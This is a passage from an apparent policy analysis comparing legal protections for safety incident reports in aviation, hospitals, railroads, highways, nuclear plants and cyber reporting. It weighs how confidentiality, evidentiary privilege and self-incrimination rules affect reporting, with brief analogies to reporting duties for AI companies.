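Even for controllers, more changed than the law. Naviair's management wrote to every controller in support of the new system, and its investigators held many briefings to address doubts about whether controllers could trust it. The company expanded from two investigators to a department of six investigators and recording specialists, partly so that everyone who filed a report would hear back. The regulator issued guidance on exactly which events to report. Within weeks of the launch, a Scandinavian airliner hit a small jet on a runway in Milan, drawing much attention to aviation safety across the region. Any of these might have increased reporting without a new law.

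Nørbjerg wasn't a neutral observer either. He had campaigned for the law as deputy chair of the controllers' association and was then responsible for making the system work at Naviair. But he volunteered the main reason to distrust his most impressive number, which makes the rest of his account more credible.

Reporting halved after 1997, once the authority could no longer keep reports confidential, and there was no briefing campaign that could explain the fall. Some of the fall may have had other causes, and Christensen's presentation does not separate mandatory reports from voluntary ones. Still, the drop when confidentiality ended and the rise when it returned are together stronger evidence that confidentiality affects reporting than either would be alone.

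Sweden's experience suggests that legal protection may not be essential. Sweden had about as much civilian air traffic as Denmark, but its controllers had no legal protection. Prosecutors could use their reports against them, and journalists could obtain the reports under freedom of information law. Even so, Swedish controllers were filing about 1,000 reports a year, close to what Naviair received in its first year under the new law. According to Nørbjerg, the Swedish system depended on trust. The regulator had persuaded the media not to publicise reports, and controllers had been using the system for more than 15 years. In 2000 a television network broadcast a recording of a conversation between a pilot and controllers. This angered controllers, but did relatively little damage to the reporting system.

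Sweden's experience suggests that people will report without legal protection if they are confident that nobody will exploit the reports. Danish controllers had lost that confidence after the prosecutions, and a promise from the regulator might not have restored it. A new law was more believable, particularly because it punished officials for leaks.

### Whether the reports were franker

The Danish figures mostly count reports, so they are better evidence of whether controllers file reports than of how candid those reports are. Filing is some evidence of candor, since a controller who reports their own separation loss is already admitting something serious, and Nørbjerg noted that many of the new reports were self-incriminating. But a controller can admit that two aircraft came too close and leave out that they were tired or distracted. Nobody seems to have compared the wording of Danish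 reports before and after the reform.

For every separation loss, Naviair's investigators also collected radar and voice recordings and then interviewed the controller in person, so they did not have to rely on the written report. They could do this because the reports were confidential but not anonymous. Controllers may have spoken more openly in these interviews because they no longer feared punishment, although Nørbjerg gives no measure of this.

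In another paper from the same workshop, M. J. O'Leary describes two reporting programmes for British Airways crews. The main one was mandatory and kept their names on file. The other was voluntary and confidential, and concentrated on human performance. O'Leary observed that crews were happy to report technical or environmental problems through the main programme but were less forthcoming when they might have performed badly themselves. This is a small piece of evidence for the candor argument, which predicts such reticence when mandatory reports have weak confidentiality. It is only an observation, though, and the second programme may have drawn out more about human error simply because it asked about it.

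Incomplete reports can still be valuable. When Naviair and the regulator checked their records after the Milan collision, they found that controllers had already reported 40 cases of aircraft or vehicles entering a runway when they should not have. A task force then found confusing signs and lighting at Danish airports and corrected what it could. The reports were useful mainly because controllers had filed them at all, and even a terse one could show which airport had a problem.

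### Prosecutors and courts

The EU regulation leaves member states to decide whether prosecutors can use a report. Its immunity applies "without prejudice to applicable national criminal law", so a country whose criminal code punishes careless endangerment can still prosecute a controller who reported a mistake. Member states may extend the use restriction to civil and criminal cases, but they do not have to. They must make sure that their aviation and judicial authorities agree in advance on how to balance the needs of justice against the continued supply of safety information, though the regulation does not specify what that balance should be.

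People in aviation had complained about prosecutors for years before the regulation. In 1998 a Boeing 767 had to abandon its take-off at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport because another aircraft was being towed across the runway. Dutch authorities prosecuted three controllers, and the court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Moxon, a journalist at the aviation news site FlightGlobal, reported EUROCONTROL's claim that the case reduced reports by 50%. EUROCONTROL was campaigning against such prosecutions at the time, so it had a reason to choose a striking example. But if the figure is right, a trial that ended without punishment reduced reporting about as much as the Danish disclosures of 1997 did.

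A few years later a EUROCONTROL official, Erik Merckx, told FlightGlobal that European air traffic safety had improved in every respect except incident reporting and data sharing. He blamed the lack of just culture protection in most European countries. When the European Commission consulted member states on revising the 2003 directive, they raised just culture more often than any other issue.

Switzerland, which is outside the EU, has had some of the most disputed cases. In March 2011, a controller cleared two aircraft to take off on intersecting runways. The second aircraft stopped in time and nobody was hurt. According to an account reposted by the aviation blog Grams luftfartsblogg (2019), the controller reported the event promptly and faced no disciplinary action, but prosecutors opened a case in 2014, which did not end in a conviction. In March 2019, a Swiss court convicted another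 controller over a 2012 incident that had caused no injuries or damage.

The argument for allowing prosecution is that filing a safety report should not exempt anyone from the criminal law. Danish courts took a middle position in late 2002, when a private pilot was tried for taking off with too little fuel and landing in a cornfield. The prosecution had begun with the pilot's own report, but during the trial it became clear that the report could not be the basis of the case. The prosecutors had to prove it from other facts, and the pilot still had to pay a fine. The law had promised freedom from prosecution, but this pilot received something closer to a use restriction.

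No passengers died in that cornfield. Nørbjerg thought the ultimate test of a protected reporting system would come when a country that had one suffered a fatal air disaster.

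## Hospitals: public mandatory reports and confidential voluntary ones

European aviation law protects both mandatory and voluntary reports. The best-known plan for American hospitals, set out in the Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (2000), would protect only voluntary ones. The report, by an expert committee on US health care, estimated that medical errors killed up to 98,000 Americans a year and blamed most errors on faulty systems rather than reckless people.

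Suppose a nurse sets a pump to deliver ten times the prescribed dose of a drug. Under the committee's plan, if the patient dies, the hospital must report the death to the state government, which investigates and makes its findings public. The patient's family can use the report in a lawsuit. If a colleague notices the mistake in time, the hospital can report it to a voluntary program, and no plaintiff can obtain that report.

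### Why the Institute of Medicine wanted two tiers

The committee designed the mandatory tier to hold hospitals accountable. It argued that the public has a right to know about unsafe conditions, and that the threat of penalties and bad publicity gives hospitals a reason to prevent errors. Requiring every hospital to report also keeps careful hospitals from bearing costs that others avoid. The committee thought requests for confidentiality and protection from liability "seem inappropriate in this context".

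The committee also saw less need for an inducement to report serious events, because it considered them "easy to identify and hard to conceal". A hospital can much more easily keep quiet about a near miss. The committee wanted to protect reports of near misses so that hospitals would disclose and correct problems before anyone got hurt.

According to the Institute, the committee's members initially disagreed. Some wanted to protect every report because the risk of litigation discouraged people from disclosing errors. Others thought that the public should see the information and that lawsuits were a legitimate way to hold people responsible. The final plan took the first approach for voluntary reports and the second for mandatory ones. The committee wrote only that fear of legal discovery "is believed to contribute to underreporting of errors", and did not base the plan on measurements of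 how much lawsuits discourage reporting.

The plan does more to get hospitals to file reports than to make those reports candid. Several states told the Institute that the reports they received from hospitals were inadequate and inconsistent. The committee proposed a standard format so that states could compare reports. But people who ran reporting systems told the committee that a report's value lies in its narrative of what happened and why.

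Removing names helps protect people who report near misses, but it works badly for serious injuries. An injured patient knows the date, the type of injury and perhaps the drug or equipment involved, so they may recognise their own case in an anonymous database. The committee therefore wanted legal protection as well as anonymity for voluntary reports, but it refused that protection for mandatory reports, where anonymity works least well.

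The committee did mention a more radical option, changing malpractice law. If patients could get compensation without proving fault, or if hospitals bore the liability instead of individual staff, people would have less reason to hide errors, and reports would need less protection. It left this idea for others to study.

### How the 2005 Act protects voluntary reports

Congress created the voluntary tier in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. The Act did not include the nationwide mandatory system that the Institute had recommended, so mandatory reporting still varies by state.

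A hospital in the voluntary system works with a patient safety organization, a public or private body that collects reports from several health care providers, looks for common causes and sends back advice. The hospital gathers material for the organization in a "patient safety evaluation system", such as a dedicated database.

The Act calls the material it protects "patient safety work product". The U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* defines this to include a hospital's report or analysis if the hospital prepared it for a patient safety organization and sent it there, and if it could improve the safety or quality of care. The definition also covers the organization's own work and the hospital's deliberations within its evaluation system. A typical example is a root cause analysis, in which a hospital examines an error to find out why it happened and how to prevent another.

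Work product is exempt from subpoenas, discovery and public records laws, and nobody may use it as evidence in a civil, criminal or disciplinary case. The exception is a criminal trial in which a judge has read the material privately and found that it contains evidence of a crime, matters to the case and is not reasonably available elsewhere. A person who knowingly or recklessly discloses identifiable material faces a penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation. A hospital also may not punish an employee for reporting in good faith.

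The Act therefore combines confidentiality with an evidentiary privilege, but it does not offer enforcement immunity.

The privilege does not cover medical records, bills or other original records, or any information that exists separately from the hospital's evaluation system. Sending a copy of such a record to a patient safety organization does not make the record privileged. The Act also leaves state reporting duties in place.

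### The 2016 guidance

Because of these exclusions, a document's legal status can depend on why somebody wrote it. *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005* (2016), guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services, gives the example of a list of staff who were present when something went wrong. If a hospital keeps the list to show that it had enough clinicians on duty, the Act does not protect it. If the hospital compiles the same list solely so that a patient safety organization can study staffing and medication errors, and no other rule requires the list, the Act may protect it.

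HHS issued the guidance partly because it suspected some providers of abusing the system. Some seemed to keep legally required records only inside the protected system, then refuse to release them. Others seemed to make the required record elsewhere, put a copy in the protected system and destroy the original. HHS responded that a required record has no federal privilege, wherever the hospital keeps it. A copy inside the system can be privileged, but it loses that status if the original becomes unavailable while the hospital still has a duty to keep it. HHS had previously taken the view that such a copy would stay protected.

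HHS's solution is for hospitals to keep two separate sets of records. A hospital that is unsure whether a state will want certain information can put it in the protected system first and remove it later, as long as it documents the removal and has not yet sent the information to the patient safety organization. Once it has sent the information, the hospital may have to repeat the work using unprotected sources. HHS had already warned providers, in a rule published in the Federal Register (2008), that they might need to do similar work both inside and outside the protected system.

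Providers can manage two sets of records if a state asks for a particular form. HHS acknowledges that they have more trouble when a duty is broad or ambiguous, because they cannot tell which information it covers.

### When one report serves two purposes

Luvetta Goff died in January 2011 from complications of spine surgery at the University of Kentucky Hospital. A surgical nurse wrote an incident report the same day. When Goff's estate sued the surgeons and asked for the report, the surgeons argued that it was patient safety work product.

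Hospital staff could create incident reports only by typing them into a web system run by the hospital's patient safety organization, which automatically received the reports every 45 days. Kentucky also required hospitals to keep incident investigation reports, and the hospital had no separate set of these. The nurse's report was therefore part of the voluntary system and also contained what the state required.

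Justice Scott's opinion for the Kentucky Supreme Court in *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014) rejected a lower court's view that the privilege covered only documents in which a hospital examines its own conduct. The privilege could also cover the underlying data, but not information normally found in an incident report that the state required, even if the hospital kept that information only in the protected system. The trial judge would have to read the report privately and separate the privileged material from the rest.

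The dissenting justices agreed that the estate was entitled to the information Kentucky required. They objected to letting judges search the protected system for it, which they thought would discourage hospitals from taking part. They would have had the estate demand that the hospital produce the required report separately. A patient safety organization joined the American Medical Association and others (2015) in asking the US Supreme Court to review the decision. They argued that it undermined the duties of patient safety organizations and the industry's efforts to reduce deaths.

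Only three of the six justices had fully supported Scott's reasoning, so it did not bind later courts. The same court revisited the question in *Baptist Health Richmond, Inc. v. Clouse* (2016), a case about another patient who died after surgery. Justice Keller wrote that a judge has no reason to review records in the protected system if the hospital has met its state duties outside that system. If it has not, the judge can review them, and the plaintiff can obtain the information that a state-required report would usually contain. The hospital has to prove that it complied. This gives hospitals a good reason to keep the two sets of records that HHS recommends.

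The court made the distinction clearer in December 2025. Marietta Jones had fallen on her way to a hospital bathroom and broken her hip. She was in an altered mental state and could not remember the fall. The trial court found that her medical record did not explain where or how it happened. The hospital refused to release its eight-page incident report or its 40-page root cause analysis.

Justice Bisig's opinion in *Baptist Healthcare System, Inc. v. Kitchen* (2025) allowed Jones to obtain the incident report but no part of the analysis, including its account of the facts. She could still look for those facts in other documents or by questioning staff under oath. The incident report was not privileged because Kentucky requires hospitals to have effective procedures for tracking incidents. The hospital's policy required nurses to report a fall before the end of their shift, and the court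 treated a report under that policy as part of meeting the state's requirement.

Kentucky's rule did not mention falls, and the hospital argued that the rule covered only events such as drug reactions and medication errors. But a fairly general duty to keep track of incidents was enough to remove the federal privilege, even if that duty did not include sending a report to the state.

Florida's duty to disclose is much broader. Its constitution gives patients access to records of "adverse medical incidents", including near misses (events that could have caused an injury but did not), which the Institute of Medicine had wanted to protect. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), the Florida Supreme Court held that a hospital could not withhold state-required incident reports by also placing them in its patient safety system. The federal privilege can therefore cover fewer records in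 states that require more of them.

A 2012 Illinois case had the opposite result. The state's professional regulator sought internal reports from the pharmacy chain Walgreen about medication errors by three pharmacists. Walgreen had made the reports only for a patient safety organization, and the court identified no state duty to keep or file them. The court held that the privilege applied and the regulator could not get the reports, so a state that wants such information has to require it in advance.

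These cases give hospitals an incentive to put as little as possible in the first report. A nurse can record that a patient fell at 3 a.m. with one caregiver present, and the hospital can save its discussion of staffing or poor supervision for the protected analysis. That may still be good for safety if the hospital writes a candid analysis and acts on it, but the patient gets the less detailed document. An AI company that used one internal report for both a mandatory and a voluntary scheme could face the same dispute.

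### States that publish reports and states that keep them confidential

The 2005 Act does not protect the reports that states require, but it lets states protect them under their own laws. Many already did so before Congress acted. The Congressional Research Service (2003) found that 21 states required general hospitals to report medical errors. Hospitals were reluctant to report because they feared malpractice suits, so states had blocked discovery of the reports, removed identifying details and accepted anonymous reports. The research service warned that these measures could make the data less useful.

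Minnesota comes closer to the Institute's plan. It requires hospitals to report a list of serious events and publishes the results by hospital, including how many events each one reported. Pennsylvania requires reports of both "serious events" and less serious "incidents", but keeps those reports confidential. It therefore collects more information than the Institute proposed but tells the public less about individual hospitals.

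Maine is an even clearer alternative to the Institute's plan. According to HHS, it requires hospitals to report the most serious events and submit a root cause analysis of each. Hospitals may also volunteer reports of near misses. Maine protects both kinds of report equally by making the information in them confidential and privileged.

In Kentucky, the hospital that treated Jones could keep its root cause analysis out of court because it had prepared the analysis for a patient safety organization. Maine requires hospitals to give the state this kind of analysis and in return keeps it out of court. The regulator can then see the hospital's own explanation of what went wrong, but an injured patient cannot. The difference from Kentucky matters for candor, although the protection alone does not show whether hospitals write franker analyses under Maine's rules.

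New York compromised in the 1990s. State law protected individual reports, but if the health department investigated and took official action, the patient and the public could see its findings. Hospitals could therefore expect some of what they reported to become public. The Institute found that New York was receiving about 20,000 reports a year.

Comparing the number of reports in Minnesota and Pennsylvania would not show whether publicity discourages hospitals from reporting, because Pennsylvania's broader duty would produce more reports even if its hospitals were no more willing to admit mistakes. The Institute's figures from other states show how much a total can depend on factors other than hospitals' willingness to report. Connecticut received almost 15,000 reports in 1996, of which 14,000 came from nursing homes. Colorado's mandatory program received 17 reports in its first two years,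 but more than 1,000 ten years later. Colorado's hospitals are unlikely to have become that much more dangerous. They may have learned what to report, or the state may have enforced the duty better.

A fairer test would need an independent count of events, perhaps from medical records, because a hospital that files few reports might be safe or might be hiding its mistakes.

### Fear of liability and other reasons for under-reporting

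The Institute concluded that people saw under-reporting as a problem in every type of program, mandatory or voluntary. One expert told it that all reporting is fundamentally voluntary, since people can avoid even a legal duty to report. A hospital may easily keep a serious event from the state even when it would struggle to hide it from the patient's family.

The Institute gave other explanations for underreporting besides fear of liability. People may not recognise an event as an error, may be unsure whether the rules cover it, or may see no benefit in reporting because nobody responds. The studies it described did not separate these causes from fear of being sued, so they cannot show how many more reports legal protection would bring in.

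Some evidence suggests that legal risk is not the only cause of underreporting. In one experiment, researchers paid people to report adverse drug reactions. Reports increased while the payments continued, but the increase did not last after the payments stopped. The payments did not reduce the legal risk of reporting, so the increase suggests that effort and lack of motivation had also discouraged people from reporting. However, a payment might also persuade someone to accept a legal risk, and the experiment concerned drug reactions rather than hospitals' mandatory reports.

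The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a more encouraging result when it worked with a sample of hospitals to improve reports about medical devices. The hospitals received training in how to identify and report errors, and quick feedback on their reports. They sent more reports, and the quality improved, which FDA staff partly credited to the feedback. This is one of the few findings about the quality of reports as well as their number, but the Institute gave no figures for the improvement. Better quality also doesn't necessarily mean greater candor, since a trained nurse might describe a faulty device more accurately without being any more willing to admit misusing it.

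Doctors also seemed to under-report drug reactions to the FDA, even though the agency does not regulate doctors and keeps reporters' identities confidential. Of roughly 235,000 reports a year, only about 10% came directly through the agency's reporting program, mainly from practitioners. Manufacturers, which had a legal duty to report, sent the other 90%. These figures understate how often doctors reported reactions, because some told the manufacturer, which then told the FDA. Still, the figures suggest that a promise of confidentiality and a regulator with no power over the reporter are not enough to make reporting routine.

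The director of a voluntary program for medication errors thought the possibility of a subpoena probably caused substantial under-reporting, although no court had ever subpoenaed the program's data. If the director was right, a regulator cannot judge whether reports need legal protection just by counting how often plaintiffs have used them, since the risk of a subpoena may deter people from reporting even if no court has issued one.

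Legal protection can also fail to cover the consequence that people fear. Federal law requires malpractice insurers to report payments made on behalf of individual doctors to a national data bank, which is closed to the public and largely closed to plaintiffs' lawyers. But the Institute heard that some doctors avoided these reports by having their names dropped from a lawsuit and the case settled in a company's name. Hospitals consult the data bank when deciding whether to let a doctor practise there, so a report could still harm a doctor's career even though the public couldn't see it.

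## Railroads, highways and nuclear plants: how US law treats compelled information

The Institute of Medicine wanted injured patients to be able to use a hospital's mandatory report in court. Ninety years earlier, Congress had barred injured people from using a railroad's mandatory report that way, and the rule is still in force.

### Railroads: public reports that plaintiffs cannot use

Suppose a worn rail breaks, a freight train derails and a crew member loses a leg. Under the U.S. Code, the railroad must file a sworn report with the Secretary of Transportation within 30 days after the end of that month, giving the accident's "nature, cause, and circumstances". If the railroad writes that its inspectors missed the worn rail, it has made a sworn admission that a plaintiff's lawyer would want to read to a jury.

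Since 1910, federal law has barred the use of any part of a railroad's mandatory accident report in a lawsuit for damages over the events it describes. The current text, on GovInfo, also covers reports by the government's own investigators. A crew member can still sue the railroad over a derailment, question the inspectors under oath and demand the maintenance records. Because the law mentions only damages suits, it does not stop a regulator from fining the railroad or a prosecutor from using the report.

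The report is also public. The regulation that applies the rule in *Reports not evidence in civil actions for damages*, as reproduced by the Federal Railroad Administration, is titled "Public examination and use of reports". Anyone can read what the railroad wrote about the broken rail, and the crew member's lawyer can use it to find out which witnesses to call. Aircraft operators get less protection because no such bar on use in damages suits covers the accident forms they file with the NTSB.

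A railroad may be tempted to blame its crew, and if its report gives human error as a cause, the employees it accuses may add their own statements. These statements are voluntary, but the regulation treats them as part of the railroad's mandatory report, so the same bar covers both.

The candor argument supports the 1910 rule, because without the bar a railroad would have a strong reason to describe the cause as vaguely as its oath allowed. The argument against the rule is that the injured person has to prove the cause again at their own expense, even though the railroad knows most about the accident. Publishing the reports makes this easier for the injured person but may also make the railroad more guarded. The bar's effect on candor is hard to measure because it has covered every railroad's monthly reports for more than a century, leaving no unprotected reports for comparison.

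### Highways: protection after years of resistance

Congress first asked for information about road hazards without protecting it. The Hazard Elimination Program gave state and local governments money to improve their most dangerous roads. To qualify, a government had to survey all its public roads, identify the hazards and rank them for repair. A government that refused lost the money but did not face a fine. The pressure to comply was still strong, and governments that complied had to write down where they expected people to get hurt.

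Such a list can expose the government that compiles it to lawsuits. Few governments can afford to fix every bad junction at once, and after a crash at one still waiting for repairs, plaintiffs could use the list to show that the government had known about the danger. States were objecting by 1976. In 1983 the US Department of Transportation recommended a ban on disclosing the data, because it thought the states' reluctance was undermining the program. In 1986, according to the legal digest from the National Academies Press, many states still did not track accident locations on all of their highways. Surveying every road is expensive, so fear of lawsuits was probably not the only reason.

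In 1987 Congress passed section 409 of the federal highway code, which kept the surveys out of evidence. Some state courts still let plaintiffs obtain them in discovery, so Congress barred that too in 1991. Other courts protected only documents that an agency had created for the program, not material it had gathered from elsewhere, so in 1995 Congress extended the section to information that an agency "collected". A law that barred AI incident reports from evidence without mentioning discovery would risk the same dispute.

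The 1995 wording reached the Supreme Court in *Pierce County v. Guillen*. Clementina Guillen-Alejandre died in a car accident at an intersection in Pierce County, Washington, in July 1996. The county had unsuccessfully sought federal money to improve the intersection and had applied again in April. That application was approved three weeks after her death. Her family asked for the intersection's accident history, and the county refused.

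A trial court ordered the county to release five documents: a state patrol list of accidents, two collision diagrams, a set of police accident reports, and a draft memo in which the county's public works director set out information for the funding application. The Washington Supreme Court then held that Congress had exceeded its powers in 1995. It saw no valid federal interest in hiding routine accident reports merely because somebody had also collected them for a federal program.

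The US Supreme Court considered three interpretations of the law. The county argued that once the public works department obtained a copy of a sheriff's accident report, the sheriff's original became privileged too. On one reading of the county's brief, even a police officer who had seen a crash could not testify about it if the department had collected the officer's summary. The family argued that the privilege should cover only documents the department had created for the program. The federal government argued that the privilege should cover everything in the department's program files, but not the originals that other agencies held for their own purposes.

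The justices unanimously chose the government's reading and upheld the law. In the full opinion, published by FindLaw, the Court explained that the program had given plaintiffs "a centralized location" for much of the evidence they needed against a state or county. The federal request for data had therefore created a new legal risk for states and counties, and Congress could remove that risk. The family could still seek the sheriff's reports from the sheriff, but they could not get the director's memo, which a lower court had found privileged and they had stopped pursuing.

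The justices thought it reasonable to expect more candor under section 409, but they cited no evidence that the surveys had improved since 1987. Because section 409 added protection to an existing duty, researchers could in principle check this by comparing each state's surveys from before and after 1987, as Nørbjerg did with Danish controllers' reports.

An AI developer that must keep a register of its models' known weaknesses is somewhat like the county, because it will usually know of more problems than it has fixed. But its complaint that the register exposes it to lawsuits is weaker, because it can often delay a release, whereas a county cannot close every risky junction while it waits for money.

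### Nuclear plants: reports the regulator could have demanded

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the companies that run US nuclear plants formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to improve safety. INPO collected accounts of significant events at the plants, including candid comments from employees, and sent its analyses to its members. It also gave them to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), on condition that the NRC would not pass them on without INPO's consent.

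In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project asked the NRC for the reports under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to federal records unless an exemption applies. The NRC refused under Exemption 4, which covers "commercial or financial information" that is "privileged or confidential".

Courts had been using a 1974 test for what counted as confidential. An agency could withhold business information if releasing it would probably make such information harder to obtain in the future, or would cause the business substantial competitive harm. The first ground gave mandatory reports little protection, because businesses would still have to file them.

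INPO's reports were voluntary, but the NRC conceded that it had ample power to make its licensees hand them over. Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson nevertheless ruled for the NRC in 1986. He thought it better for the agency to receive the reports voluntarily than under compulsion, which would be "less conducive to candor, accuracy, and timeliness".

In 1991 a panel of appeals judges asked for testimony from ordinary plant employees about whether confidentiality affected their willingness to talk to INPO's analysts. This would have been unusually direct evidence on candor, even though the witnesses would have known what their employers hoped to hear. But the full court agreed to rehear the case and threw out the panel's decision, including its request for testimony.

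In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), the full D.C. Circuit ruled for the NRC by seven votes to four. It kept the 1974 test for information that the law requires but created an easier one for information that a business volunteers. An agency could withhold volunteered information if the business would not customarily release it to the public. The majority called it "a matter of common sense" that people would stop cooperating if the government betrayed their confidences.

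An agency might still withhold mandatory reports if it could show that publication would make them less reliable. The court required no such proof for voluntary reports, because it presumed that secrecy was necessary to induce them.

Critical Mass warned that agencies and companies could use the new rule to avoid public scrutiny by agreeing to voluntary submission of information the agency would otherwise have required. The group alleged that the NRC had planned to expand its mandatory reporting until INPO offered to run a voluntary system instead. The majority replied that the Act did not oblige an agency to use its powers in the way that would make the most information public. This answered the legal point, but agencies and companies still had an incentive to avoid scrutiny this way.

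Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on the court, argued in dissent that the public needed the reports to judge how well the NRC was doing its job, and that companies could make information confidential just by withholding it long enough to establish a custom. She pointed to an earlier case in which a judge ordered the release of information about animal tests and consumer complaints concerning silicone breast implants. The supplier had given the information to the FDA voluntarily, but the judge ordered its release partly because the agency could have compelled the supplier to provide it. She warned that under the majority's test, companies would fight much harder to keep such material secret.

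The disagreement is about whether an order would have produced the same information. The NRC could have demanded every report that INPO had already written, but it would have had more trouble compelling plant employees to be as frank in the next one. If employees expected the public to read that report, INPO's own members might have learned less from it too. This is a good argument for protecting candid analysis, but it applies equally to analysis the law requires. The majority's rule could keep a safety report secret if the regulator requested it, yet make the same report public if the regulator ordered it.

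### One test for both kinds of report

The Supreme Court rejected the two tests in 2019, in a case about food stamps. A newspaper, the Argus Leader, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much money individual stores received through the program. Lower courts found the evidence of competitive harm speculative and ordered the department to release the figures. The department did not appeal, so a grocers' trade group took over the case and won by six votes to three, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. Ginsburg, by then a justice, joined a partial dissent.

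Justice Gorsuch's majority opinion relied on what "confidential" meant in 1966, when Congress passed the Act. A dictionary from the time defined it as "private" or "secret" and did not mention competitive harm. Information is therefore confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given some assurance that it will too. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* quotes the opinion as finding no persuasive reason to give one word "two such radically different constructions" for voluntary and compelled information.

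The decision mostly helped companies that have to report. They no longer need to show substantial competitive harm, and one federal court in Washington, cited in the Department of Justice's guide to the Act, concluded that the old test for voluntary information now governs mandatory information too. But the Supreme Court was interpreting a word and did not find that secrecy makes mandatory reports more candid, so the decision gives little support to that argument.

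Some of the old distinction survives in practice. The Supreme Court left open whether information counts as confidential only if the government promised to keep it secret. The Washington court suggested that it may have done so because the government often makes no such promise when it compels people to submit information. Other courts, including a federal court in California in a 2020 case about injury data from Amazon warehouses, have held that a company loses its claim to confidentiality if the agency said beforehand that it would disclose the information. An agency can therefore still treat the two kinds of report differently by promising to keep voluntary reports secret and announcing that it will publish mandatory ones.

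A 2016 amendment to the Act may also preserve part of the distinction. Even if an exemption applies, an agency can withhold information only if it reasonably foresees harm from disclosure. Some judges have asked whether disclosure would hurt the company and so discourage others from submitting similar information. That is easier to show for a voluntary report than for one that companies must file. The federal appeals court in New York looks only at harm to the company's commercial or financial interests, which could be the same for both kinds of report.

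For incident reports, the word "commercial" may matter more than "confidential." Varadarajan's *Narrowing FOIA’s Exemption for Business Secrets* (2024) describes a 2023 decision about the companies that supplied the government with an execution drug. The court held that information must be commercial in itself, and that the prospect of bad publicity is not enough. In 1998, another court refused to treat records of medical emergencies on airline flights as commercial merely because the emergencies happened during a commercial operation. In *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Labor* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld an order to disclose federal contractors' workforce reports. According to Seyfarth's *Federal Contractor EEO‑1 Reports Set for February Release After FOIA Litigation* (2026), the court held that the data was not commercial.

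On this reasoning, an AI company could probably keep details of a model's design secret, but might struggle to hide that the model had harmed someone. Even INPO's reports might be harder to protect now. An appeals panel called them commercial in 1987 because their release could affect the power companies' fortunes, and the 2023 decision suggests that this reason would no longer be enough. The reports' descriptions of how the plants operated might still qualify as commercial.

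Exemption 4 is only a default. Congress can write separate rules for a particular kind of report, as it did in CIRCIA, which restricts how the government may use companies' cyber incident reports.

### The right against self-incrimination

Congress protected railroads and counties even though the Constitution did not require it to. The Fifth Amendment's right against self-incrimination belongs to individuals, and they can invoke it only when they risk criminal punishment, not a lawsuit or the loss of a job.

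In *California v. Byers* (1971), the Supreme Court considered how this right applies to accident reports. California required drivers who damaged property in an accident to stop and give their name and address. Prosecutors charged a driver named Byers with unsafe passing and with failing to stop and identify himself. He argued that stopping would have helped them prove the first charge.

California's highest court had accepted that the risk to Byers was real, but it upheld the law by adding a use restriction. Drivers had to identify themselves, and prosecutors could not use this disclosure, or evidence derived from it, to convict them over the accident. The US Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the Constitution did not require this restriction. Four of the five justices in the majority stressed that the law regulated all drivers and was not aimed at suspected criminals, and they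 thought giving a name was a neutral act. The fifth, Justice Harlan, thought the risk of incrimination was real but outweighed by the state's need for the information and the small amount it demanded.

*Byers* shows that a state may require people to identify themselves after an accident, but it gives much weaker support for making them explain what they did wrong. An incident report that explains why a safeguard failed reveals far more than a name and address.

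The required records doctrine reaches further. In *Shapiro v. United States* (1948), the Court allowed prosecutors to use sales records that a fruit and vegetable wholesaler had to keep under wartime price controls. The Court later set three conditions for the doctrine: the government's purpose must be essentially regulatory, the records must be of a kind the business customarily keeps, and they must have taken on some of the character of public documents. A developer's routine test logs would meet these conditions more easily than an engineer's newly written account of a mistake.

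If the right does apply, the government can still force a person to testify, provided that prosecutors don't use the testimony or anything they learn from it against that person. Under *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), they may still bring a case on independent evidence. California's court had tried to give drivers similar protection.

The Supreme Court denied companies the right against self-incrimination in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906). In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), it held that even the sole owner of a company had to hand over company records that might incriminate him personally. Prosecutors could use the records against him but could not tell the jury that he had produced them. The Court treated spoken answers differently in *Curcio v. United States* (1957), where a union official who had to produce the union's records could refuse to say where the missing ones were, since his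 answer might incriminate him.

European human rights law also distinguishes between a person's answers and existing documents. In the 1980s British government inspectors questioned Ernest Saunders, a former chief executive of Guinness, about the company's conduct during a takeover. He could have gone to prison for refusing to answer. Prosecutors later read the interview transcripts to the jury at his fraud trial, and the jury convicted him. In *Saunders v. United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights held that this use of his answers made the trial unfair. It did not object to the questioning itself, and it said the right not to incriminate oneself does not generally cover material that exists independently of the suspect's will, such as documents seized under a warrant.

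Companies have slightly more protection under EU law than under US law. In *Orkem v. Commission* (1989), a competition case, the EU's top court held that the European Commission could make a company provide facts and documents but could not force it to admit to an infringement. An AI company might similarly argue that it does not have to say whether it broke the AI Act, but it would be less likely to succeed in withholding a description of the incident.

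The fairness argument therefore gives an AI company little legal protection against a US reporting duty. A legislature may still make the policy choice that using a mandatory report against its author is unfair, as Congress seems to have done for counties. At most, these cases support a use restriction, not making a company's report confidential or excusing the company from penalties.

The argument is stronger for an engineer who could face criminal charges. If a regulator questioned the engineer directly, the engineer could refuse to give incriminating answers unless the government promised not to use them. But AI reporting laws usually put the duty on the company, and the engineer may speak only to the company's lawyers. The Fifth Amendment generally does not stop a private employer from firing someone who refuses to answer its questions. The company may then have to include the engineer's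 account in its mandatory report, and prosecutors could use it to build a case against the engineer. A reporting law could prevent this, without protecting the company, by barring prosecutors from using an engineer's statements, or evidence derived from them, against that engineer.

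## Cyber incidents: the same protection for both kinds of report

US courts took decades to settle on one secrecy test for volunteered and compelled information. For cyber incidents, Congress settled the question in the same law that made companies report them. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) protects mandatory and voluntary reports on the same terms, and a company that fails to report an incident when required can lose that protection.

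### Who must report, and how fast

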